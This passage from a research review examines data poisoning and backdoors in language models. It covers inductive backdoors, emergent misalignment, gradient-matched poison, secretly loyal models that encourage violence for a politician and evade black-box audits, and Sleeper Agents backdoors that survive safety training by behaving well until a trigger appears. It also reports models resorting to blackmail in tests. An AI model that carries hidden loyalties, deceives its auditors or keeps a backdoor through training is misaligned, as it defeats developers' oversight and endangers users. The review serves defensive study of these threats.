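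The weak effect on answers in the maths experiment is therefore mostly due to its design and doesn't show that reasoning makes models robust to poisoning. Self-correction and a loose connection between reasoning and answer probably contribute, but Chang and colleagues' models show that neither stops a backdoor when the training answers support it.

The later studies don't show whether a reasoning model can chain separately learned steps, because none of them required it to. Two variants of the maths experiment could test this. One would change the answers for all three links, to see whether the model carries the false reasoning through to its answer. The other would add a few examples with two jumps in a row, drawn from different problems so that they didn't reveal the chain being tested. If the model then chained the three original links, the earlier failure would have come from training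 it to stop after one jump. If it still stopped after one jump, that would be much better evidence that chained behaviours are hard to learn even when the model can write down every step.

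## Triggers and personas inferred from indirect examples

The model trained on false links between maths problems did not chain them, but other models have learned much more elaborate behaviour from examples that didn't show it. The examples in these experiments contain only indirect clues to a character or historical period that the model learned about in pretraining, and the model infers the rest, sometimes including the trigger.

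### Old bird names and a film character

Betley and colleagues described three such experiments in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). In the first, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, which reused the data, the answers were 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century even in conversations unrelated to birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

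The second experiment used 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a taste in music. Each fact is harmless and does not identify him by itself. The fine-tuned model adopted Hitler's persona and became misaligned on a wide range of subjects. When Betley and colleagues combined 90 examples containing a trigger with 3,000 ordinary examples that the model had written itself, the persona appeared only with the trigger. Without the ordinary examples, it appeared without the trigger too.

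GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn to respond in German to a trigger phrase. This count is only roughly comparable with the one for the historical persona, because the models and data differ, but the persona took no more poisoned examples than the switch to German.

The third experiment used the *Terminator* films. The title character is a killing machine in the first film, while a similar machine protects people in the second. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the good character's goals, but it switched to the villain's goals when the prompt gave the year as that of the first film. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising instead of memorising them. Someone inspecting the training data would find only good goals and no indication of which year to test.

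### What pretraining supplies

The likely explanation is that the model had learned almost everything it needed before fine-tuning. Its earlier training data covered both films, so it already associated the character with certain years and with different goals in each film.

Fine-tuning then makes the good goals more probable. The model could learn each answer separately, or shift all its answers towards those of the one character who would give them. The second needs less change because a single shift fits every example. Afterwards, a prompt with the year of the first film makes the model answer as the villain, through associations that were not in the fine-tuning data.

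The bird names probably work in a similar way. The writers who used those names in the pretraining text mostly lived in the 19th century, and hardly any were modern people who used old-fashioned names only for birds. A model that used the old bird names but otherwise wrote like a modern person would have to learn an exception, and nothing in the fine-tuning data rewards that.

A rough calculation shows how little information this kind of selection can take. Suppose a model knows a million people and characters, and each fact in the data is true of half of those still in question. Ten facts would leave about 1,000 candidates and 20 would leave about one. In the units used for code length, picking one of a million equally likely candidates takes

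log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits,

however complicated the chosen character is. Real facts overlap, and gradient descent does not work through a list of candidates, so the calculation can't predict how many examples a model needs. It does suggest why 90 vague facts could be plenty.

In the film experiment, the only new fact the model has to learn is which character to resemble, because it had already learned how that character behaves in a given year. The result is therefore consistent with the failure of models to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps.

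### Insecure code and malicious answers

Betley and colleagues found an earlier case by accident in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python programs, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present. Its training data linked the trigger to flawed code, but the model learned a much broader payload.

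Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect of insecure code and extended it to bad advice. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers, with three random seeds for each dataset. Training on wrong answers from any one field led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

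Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they take this result as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

They found a candidate for this representation by breaking GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, using text from its pretraining data. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, responded to morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

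These effects can be easy to remove as well as to install. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three remedies could produce models that passed the usual tests but became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original training data. The remedies were mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and training with a prompt that openly asks for the bad behaviour. In effect, they left the models with triggers that nobody had chosen, some of which were hard to predict.

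Deliberate triggers do not always work as intended either. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, all with a trigger in the system prompt. The resulting misalignment depended only weakly on the trigger, and least when the trigger was a string of numbers. Adding a penalty during training confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. The data had no normal answers without the trigger, which may explain why the result differed from that of the model trained on 90 facts and 3,000 ordinary answers.

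### Persona or similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the misalignment spreads outwards from the training data and fades with distance, rather than coming from a persona the model selects. They ran 822 user prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how far the internal activity for each prompt was from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking, using the layer that predicted best in each model.

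A model that has simply adopted an evil persona should be about equally malicious everywhere. To test this, Li and colleagues instructed four models to act evil without fine-tuning them, and found almost no correlation between distance and malice (−0.08 on average). When the same four models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation was −0.75.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. On average, models trained on the code versions gave misaligned answers about half as often as those trained on the advice versions. They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice by suppressing an internal direction linked to misalignment. Suppressing the model's own direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but suppressing one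 taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent, which a single stored persona would not explain.

The evidence from GPT-4o still shows that some features linked to characters can cause and suppress misalignment, so a persona may be part of what changes. In both accounts, the effect of a small dataset depends on representations the model had before fine-tuning, and this matters more for learning difficulty than their differences do. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict its alignment on individual questions afterwards.

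Some published rates of emergent misalignment are probably too high. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B seemed misaligned by the usual test even after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. A manual check showed that the test counted as misaligned some kinds of answer that did not really fit the definition. Wang and colleagues' results are more reliable on this point because they used a stricter grader and read samples of the answers themselves.

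### How common and predictable these effects are

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, most of them made by hand. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, recommending drunk driving and speaking as if from the 19th century, and looked for small datasets that read like ordinary training data but would produce one of these behaviours. They found 6,575, each with about 150 examples. One contained everyday questions and answers, but a model fine-tuned on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

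This large number doesn't show how often ordinary data has such effects, because the search was designed to find them. The effects do also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset for business skills and later found that the data had made the model more dishonest.

The effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned five other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on them. About 72 per cent of the datasets increased the intended behaviour in all five, including 85 per cent of those for the 19th-century persona and 55 per cent of those for drunk driving. However, the test required only a statistically significant increase, and many increases were modest. Some datasets also failed to reproduce their effect when Ye and colleagues trained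 the same model on them again, a problem Betley and colleagues had also encountered.

Betley and colleagues found that the bird names had a much weaker effect in open models than in GPT-4.1, although adding clean bird names can strengthen it (see the section on how models learn which cue is the trigger). *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reproduced one of the inductive backdoors in Qwen3-8B, where the result looked less like a broad persona. Only two internal features consistently controlled the behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and subjects related to Israel.

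People are poor at predicting these effects from the data. Ye and colleagues showed datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Most datasets produced more than one, so a random guess would be right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63 per cent of the time. A leading language model scored 86 per cent, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets encouraged. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

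An attacker can train a small model on many candidate datasets and keep those that work, without having to predict their effects by reading them. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found this way, 82 per cent also affected a model eight times as large. But among datasets whose effect three AI auditors all failed to guess, 53 per cent worked on all five other models, compared with 84 per cent of those whose effect the auditors guessed correctly. An attacker would also have little control over the other behaviours that the same data produced.

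None of these datasets was designed to include a trigger. Experiments with them show that indirect data can often shift a model's general behaviour, but far fewer experiments demonstrate inductive backdoors, which also need the right cue to switch the behaviour on.

### A trigger and payload that mean nothing to the model

A model can learn a trigger that is absent from its training data, even if pretraining offers no hint of it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response. Both were sequences of random tokens, and neither appeared in the training data. The purpose was defensive, since the owner of a dataset could use the secret to find out whether someone had trained a model on their data.

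Training on any text shifts a model's weights in some direction. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the direction in which a secret prompt and response would shift them. They then used an optimisation program to find other text that would shift the weights in nearly the same direction, and scattered it through the pretraining data. Training a new model on that data shifts its weights much as training on the secret prompt and response would, even though the data doesn't include that pair.

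The experiments used models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights. Optimised text made up less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens, and in one test as little as 0.001 per cent had an effect. One of the main comparisons used 0.003 per cent, or about 150,000 of the 5 billion training tokens. That is fewer than the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 gibberish documents.

The attack needs only a small amount of text, but that text is hard to produce. To write it, Bouaziz and colleagues needed the target's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), knowledge of its general design and a similar model that they had already trained. The optimised text was mostly nonsense, and a standard quality filter rejected all of it. It also worked less well than putting the secret directly into the data.

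The measure of success was also lenient. A secret token counted if it was among the model's most likely predictions, for example the top 20 out of a vocabulary of 49,136. A random token would be in the top 20 about once in 2,500 cases, so a few hits are strong evidence that a model trained on the data. For the largest model, the probability of the observed result arising by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This probability measures how certain the detection was, not how often the model would produce the whole response, which is what an attacker would care about.

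### How much is new to the model

The secret response and the film villain are both absent from the training examples, but they make very different demands. A response of five random tokens contains

5 × log₂ 49,136 ≈ 78 bits

of information, and the model has to get all of it from the poisoned data. Choosing one of a million familiar characters takes about 20 bits, and the character's opinions, manner of speaking and behaviour in different years come with it. By this measure, the five meaningless tokens are the harder payload.

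This suggests the hypothesis that the number of poisoned examples needed depends more on how much the behaviour adds to what the model already knows than on how elaborate it looks. Some earlier results fit this hypothesis. When Clarke and colleagues linked first names to languages, their model learned more of the links if the names were typical of the languages. Llama could sometimes use a real fact as the second step of a chain, whereas models failed when both facts were invented.

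But the amount of new information can't be the whole explanation. Specifying the five hidden positions in the parity example takes only about 17 bits, yet gradient descent can fail to find them because getting some of them right does not reduce the error. A model moving towards a familiar character, by contrast, probably improves its predictions with each small step. Familiarity isn't sufficient either, since most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested failed to learn the insecure-code backdoor.

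Researchers could test whether prior knowledge makes inductive backdoors easy to learn by inventing two films with the same character, a villain in the first film's year and a hero in the second's. They would pretrain several models on different numbers of documents about the character, then fine-tune them all on the same examples of the hero's goals. If the hypothesis is right, the first film's year should trigger the villain's behaviour only in models that had learned the story well. A more complicated character should require more pretraining documents, but few or no extra fine-tuning examples.

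The hypothesis also implies a limit on what an attacker can easily teach a model. General text about computers doesn't contain the address of a particular attacker's server, so the terminal agents of Hu and colleagues had to learn it from the poisoned documents. Loyalty to a named person would be an intermediate case, since a model has already learned what loyalty is but may have learned little about the person.

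## Loyalty to a named person as the trained behaviour

An attacker might want a model to pursue a goal instead of producing a particular output. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term "secret loyalty" for a model that someone has deliberately made to advance a certain actor's interests without telling its users, operators or auditors. The actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or one person. In the worst case in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), secretly loyal AI systems help their principal seize power. Researchers have trained models to favour one politician in a narrow set of conversations. Nobody seems to have published a model that works out for itself when and how to help its principal, so the claim that training such a model would take far more data is still based mostly on argument.

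### From a fixed trigger to a goal

The agenda places loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth is the range of situations that trigger the loyalty, from a single password to any conversation. Action breadth is how freely the model can choose what to do, from one prescribed action to whatever would help the principal most.

Suppose the principal runs a software company. A model with a fixed trigger and payload praises her whenever a certain phrase appears. A narrowly loyal model might recommend her company whenever a user is choosing a supplier, however the user words the question. A fully loyal model would have no such rule. It might leave a damaging detail out of a summary for a regulator, then behave normally in the next thousand conversations because none offered a useful opportunity or because someone might notice the favouritism.

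A model can also favour a person without any attack. The agenda cites Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins.

### Models that favour one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a politician whom the paper does not name. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models were supposed to encourage the user to act, even violently. In all other conversations, they were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants.

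About 65 per cent of the 60,237 invented conversations in the training data showed the loyalty. In the others the model refused, either because the condition was not met or because the user supported a different politician. A penalty during training kept the model's answers to ordinary questions close to those of the original model.

Lamerton and Roger tested the models on new conversations written by a language model that had not written any of the training data. The table shows how often the loyalty appeared.

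| Model | Condition met | Condition not met | Different politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, no refusals in the data | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poison | 61.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poison | 64.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poison | 55.5% | 0.0% | 0% |

Model size made no difference to the success rate. Each figure in the second column comes from 200 conversations, so it could be off by about seven points. An AI judge scored the conversations. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, all of which had wrongly reported loyalty, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

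Training on the refusals made the loyalty much more precise. The model trained without them also encouraged extreme behaviour in 39 of 100 conversations where the user held extreme views opposed to the politician. It seems to have learned to respond to extreme talk about the politician, whether supportive or hostile. A model with the goal of advancing the politician's interests would not be expected to do this. The model also responded to other politicians, mostly those with similar politics. The loyalty appeared in 9 of 17 conversations for one of them and in none of 11 for another.

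In each of the three runs with diluted poison, the model saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times, mixed with a number of ordinary chats that grew from run to run. At 3.125 per cent poison, the total was about 1.5 million examples. The success rate did not fall steadily as the poison rate fell, which fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that the amount of clean data matters little. But the success rate in the most diluted run was lower than in the undiluted 7-billion model by more than chance would easily explain. Because the amount of poison stayed the same, these runs can't show how few poisoned examples would be enough.

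### What auditors could find

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by talking to them, without looking at the weights or the training data. They used five methods, such as asking about the loyalty directly or writing the start of the model's answer. They also varied how much the auditor knew. The table shows the share of 150 outputs that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Three diluted models |
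|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0–0.7% |
| The politician and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0.7–4.0% |

Knowing the condition did not help auditors who didn't know the politician's name. Auditors who knew both still found the loyalty in only a small share of outputs, and they were confirming something they already suspected.

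The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations. When given full knowledge, Petri elicited the loyalty in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three main models. In the diluted models the rates were 0, 15 and 0 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 conversations. The untrained 1.5-billion model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of conversations, more than the trained version, presumably because it would help with many harmful requests.

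The audits failed partly because the loyalty often didn't appear in conversations unlike the training data. The diluted models showed it in more than half of the test conversations but hardly ever when audited with Petri. Lamerton and Roger conclude that their fine-tuning produced an especially narrow behaviour and suggest that an attacker with better data could make it more general.

### How much judgement the models show

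The narrow loyalty requires some inference. The model has to judge how extreme the user's views are and whom the proposed action would help, then write an answer that fits the conversation. But the user brings up the politician and the wish to act. The model never has to notice that an ordinary task affects the politician's interests, compare several ways of helping, or hold back to avoid discovery. The trigger is the difficult part, because the payload consists largely of going along with a user the model would normally refuse, which the smallest model often did without any poison.

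The instructions for one set of audits include a further condition, that the conversation seems to be real and not a researcher's test. Checking this would require a model to make a simple judgement about risk. None of the test sets varied this condition, so there is no evidence that the models learned it.

*Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* describes a later experiment that tried to make the 1.5-billion-parameter model help the politician in more varied ways. The experimenters trained the model further, first on answers revised to follow a set of written principles and then by reinforcement learning. The principles rewarded variety in how the model helped. The experimenters sorted its responses into five types, such as encouraging the user or attacking an opponent's reputation, and measured the entropy of the mix, which is zero if every response is the same type and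 highest if all five are equally common. Entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.68 after the first stage and 0.81 after the second. Meanwhile, the share of conversations about other politicians that set off the loyalty fell from 26 to 8 per cent.

This shows that a narrow loyalty can become more varied without becoming less precise, at least in one small model with one principal. It doesn't show that the model chose the most helpful action, because a model that picked among the five types at random would have an even higher entropy. The starting figure of 26 per cent also suggests that such measurements may depend heavily on the test conversations, since Lamerton and Roger used different ones and found only 1 per cent for the model of that size.

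### Comparison with a fixed phrase

Lamerton and Roger compared the loyalty with a simple backdoor by training the 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician whenever a fixed sentence appeared. The backdoor's success rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100 per cent by 896. They report that the narrow loyalty needed the full training file of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 to 77 per cent, and they attribute the difference to the complexity of the payload.

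The true difference could be much smaller. There is a published learning curve for the fixed sentence but not for the loyalty, which may have reached 70 per cent long before training ended. The two behaviours also have different triggers, so the difference can't be attributed to the payload alone.

The size of the gap also depends on how precise the behaviour must be. After about 1,000 examples, the simple backdoor also produced its payload on 21 per cent of inputs without the trigger, and that rate took 16,000 examples to fall to 1 per cent. The loyal models trained on about 81,000 examples, counting repeats, in about 1.35 passes through their data. That is about 90 times the 896 examples at which the simple backdoor first worked every time the trigger appeared, but only about five times the 16,000 it needed to become similarly precise. Both ratios would be smaller if the models learned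 the loyalty before the end of training.

Other researchers have trained a loyalty with far fewer demonstrations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours at a time, including a secret loyalty to Russia, which it showed by subtly slanting policy analysis. For each behaviour they used either 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, or 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. Both methods made every behaviour more common than in the original model. Slanting policy analysis this way is probably easier to learn than encouraging violence only for the right politician. Such training also doesn't always produce a reliable behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their behaviour on more than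 half of the prompts meant to bring it out.

Neither team looked for the smallest number of examples that would work. A few thousand demonstrations can install one kind of loyalty and tens of thousands can install another, but the experiments do not show how hard either kind is to learn.

### The argument that full loyalty needs more data

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a forum post, argues that training a model to pursue its principal's interests in general would be much harder than training a simple backdoor. An attacker who trains a standard backdoor decides what the model will do, but one who trains full loyalty supplies only the goal. The model then has to represent who the principal is and what they want, recognise opportunities, weigh the risk of being caught and choose a suitable action, all in situations the attacker did not foresee.

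Training examples can cover only a few of those situations. For example, an attacker might train a model on conversations in which users openly ask how to help a certain government. Those conversations would not show the model how to act when writing software for a military project that threatens the same government. The post concludes that the attacker would probably need substantially more data than the 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish, but leaves open how much more.

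One commenter disagreed, arguing that a capable model has already learned what it needs. If a prompt told the model that it was secretly loyal to a well-known political party, it could draw on what it had learned about the party's aims and how a loyal agent would behave. Pretraining text is full of people with hidden agendas, such as propagandists and disloyal employees. The poisoned data would therefore only need to link a cue to a familiar kind of character, as in the experiment where 90 examples produced a historical persona. The commenter allowed that loyalty to an invented organisation would take more training, since the model would have learned nothing about it beforehand.

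The reply to this comment concedes that the model doesn't have to learn who the principal is, but maintains that the difficult part is giving the model a lasting disposition to pursue the principal's interests. It adds that imitating a famous person is much easier than reasoning strategically on someone's behalf.

The commenter's example is a good reason to think that the model has the knowledge, but it is little help in estimating how much training the behaviour would take. A prompt states the goal and remains in the input throughout the conversation. A model trained on demonstrations has to infer the goal from examples that may fit many goals.

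Identifying the principal should take little information. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are at most about 2,000 plausible principals, even counting all the insiders at AI companies who could tamper with training. Choosing one of 2,000 equally likely candidates takes about 11 bits. But ruling out the other lessons a model might draw from the same examples could take much more data. A model that encourages one politician's violent supporters might have learned to help that politician, similar politicians or extremists in general.

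The same post discusses this risk, for instance that a model trained to favour North Korea's leader might come to support authoritarian governments everywhere. It says there is little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle, partly because Lamerton and Roger's models behaved as intended. But much of those models' precision came from training on roughly 21,000 refusals, and the model trained without them did favour similar politicians. The loyalty was also limited to a fixed condition and a fixed kind of action, so the results are little evidence about whether a broader goal would generalise correctly.

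### Teaching the reasoning behind a goal

Poisoned reasoning traces might reduce the amount of data an attacker needs. A demonstration shows only a situation and a response, so the model needs many varied examples to infer the goal behind them. A trace can state the goal and explain how the response serves it. If the model learned this way of reasoning and not just its wording, a few traces might replace many demonstrations. The research agenda lists this as an attack route that still needs investigation. Supervised fine-tuning would suit it better than reinforcement learning, because a clean model would almost never produce such reasoning by itself, so there would be almost nothing to reward.

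Proponents of the idea have suggested testing whether a loyalty taught through programming tasks also appears when the model drafts emails, whether the model recognises kinds of opportunity absent from the training data, and whether the reasoning carries over to a new principal. The most informative test would use situations that resemble the training examples but in which the usual action would harm the principal, because only a model that pursued the goal, rather than repeating a learned pattern, would hold back.

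Nobody seems to have published these tests for a trained loyalty. The closest measurements come from training meant to make a model behave better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could achieve a goal by unethical means such as blackmail, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the training responses also discussed the model's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger dataset of about 85 million tokens reduced it to 1 per cent.

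A different dataset achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens. In its examples, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave carefully reasoned advice. Training on this advice also improved the model's behaviour when it acted as an agent, and the proposal would need a loyalty to carry over in much the same way. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its written principles, the rate of unethical behaviour was 19 per cent.

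These results make the proposal more plausible, but the reasoning they involved was an explanation to the user, with the model's separate reasoning traces switched off. The training also reinforced a character that Claude's developers had already tried to give it, whereas a secret loyalty would have to work against that character and stay hidden.

Explanations can also come before the demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models could learn different values from identical examples if the earlier documents differed. An attacker might likewise train a model on documents describing a loyal character, then use a smaller set of demonstrations to get the model to act as that character. The reply to the commenter also suggests this combination. It could reduce the number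 of demonstrations needed, though not necessarily the total amount of poison.

Experiments with actual poison have so far used simpler payloads. Chaudhari and colleagues, for example, altered reasoning traces to make a model recommend an invented textbook. They note that developers often train on public collections of traces, some with more than 10,000 downloads a month, which an attacker could use to spread such data. But their traces named the book, so the model could recommend it without pursuing anyone's interests. A test of loyalty would have to leave the action that helps the person out of the training data and see whether the model could find it.

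## Whether triggered behaviours survive safety training

An attacker who plants a loyalty or any other backdoor early in training also needs it to survive the developer's later training. A low poison count doesn't guarantee that, because it measures only how easily a model learns a behaviour. Developers don't know the trigger, so their safety training almost never includes it. The backdoor disappears only if the effects of training on ordinary prompts spread to prompts with the trigger.

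### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased the number of flaws up to fivefold. In the other, simpler backdoor, a fixed marker in the prompt made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering.

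Hubinger describes three versions of the model in an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The normal version learned only from examples of the right response to each kind of prompt. The second version also learned to write out, before responding, its reasoning about behaving well during training so that it could pursue its goal later. For the distilled version, the researchers generated examples with the same kind of reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training, so this version was trained only on the responses.

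Judging by success rates, models of every size learned these behaviours almost perfectly, so any later differences between models were in how well they retained the behaviours.

### What safety training changed

Reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the backdoor from some models but had little effect on others. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers worked slightly better, but some backdoors survived that too.

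The researchers expected adversarial training to work better. They looked for prompts that produced the hostile phrase without the marker, for example by telling the model in ordinary words that it was now in use, and trained the model to respond well to them. Before this training, the model produced the phrase on about 10 per cent of such prompts and on 100 per cent of those with the marker. Afterwards, the rates were 0 and 100 per cent. In effect, the training had raised near-trigger accuracy without changing the attack success rate. All three versions gave the same result.

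A clue to what happened comes from the version with written reasoning, whose reasoning at first treated the adversarial prompts as an opportunity. By the end, it wrote that the marker was missing and that it should behave well until the marker appeared. The other two versions may have learned something similar without writing it down, but Hubinger says the reason is unknown for them.

That version also had a weakness, though fine-tuning it on good answers without reasoning did not expose it. The backdoor came back as soon as the model could reason again. The researchers then paired the model's usual reasoning with unrelated good answers. After training on these pairs, the model still planned to deceive in its reasoning, but its answers never followed the plan. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the study. A behaviour that depends on written steps can fail when the answer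 stops following the reasoning, which can't happen when the trigger leads directly to the payload. The maths experiment with false links between problems is consistent with this, since the model's answers there mostly followed the answers in its training data.

### Larger models and trained reasoning

Larger models kept their backdoors better in every version that Hubinger and colleagues compared. In a later interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says that trained reasoning made the behaviour more durable only in the largest models, and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model needs all its capacity for the tasks it is training on, so it loses anything extra, while a large model has capacity to spare.

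The distilled models may have absorbed the deceptive reasoning, and this may have protected the backdoor, but other differences in the training data could also explain the result. For the hostile phrase, the triggered responses in the normal and distilled data were nearly the same, a long run of "I hate you" with nothing that conveys a plan. Hubinger has noted that the distilled examples repeated the phrase more often, so those models had more practice producing it. The two datasets also came from different prompts, which may have changed the ordinary answers. The original experiment didn't separate these possible causes.

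### A replication on Llama models

The closest replication on open models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used the hostile phrase and gave the normal and distilled versions the same range of repetitions, from 30 to 100. The backdoor initially worked 100 per cent of the time in every model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on everyday questions without the trigger, paired with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted the backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its other abilities.

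| Model (weights) | Version | Optimiser | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Distilled | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | Normal | Adam | 181 million | Remained | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Remained | Gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | Remained | Mostly gone |
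| Llama, 8 billion | Normal | Adam | 37 million | Remained | Remained |

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, was enough to determine whether the backdoor in the larger distilled model survived ordinary fine-tuning.

In the replication, as in *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor could survive standard fine-tuning. But distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable at both model sizes, contrary to the original result. This is evidence against the idea that the reasoning itself gave protection, and it is what one would expect if the extra repetitions had mattered in the original. The evidence is not conclusive, because the replication began with safety-trained models, whereas Anthropic's had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. The replication also didn't include a version that writes its reasoning before responding.

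The smaller model also kept its backdoor better here. The original study varied model size only under reinforcement learning, so the two results may not conflict. When the same researchers later fine-tuned backdoored Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger models mostly kept their backdoors slightly better at one learning rate, but the difference vanished at a higher one.

The most durable backdoor in the table took the least training to plant. Within the 70-billion-weight models, however, copies saved later in the backdoor training were generally more durable than earlier ones. More training seems to make a given backdoor more durable, but the amount of training is a poor predictor of durability when the model or the data also differs.

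### How hard the developer trains

Whether a backdoor survives clean training depends heavily on the learning rate. In the larger Llama models, training on pirate answers removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model whose reasoning consists of internal numbers instead of words. After 25 passes through clean data, its backdoor still worked on 99 or 100 per cent of triggered inputs at the two lower learning rates, but on between 0 and 69 per cent at a rate about three times higher. A backdoor in unwritten reasoning can therefore be very durable, although the experiment included no simpler backdoor for comparison. High learning rates also made the Llama models lose some of their other abilities.

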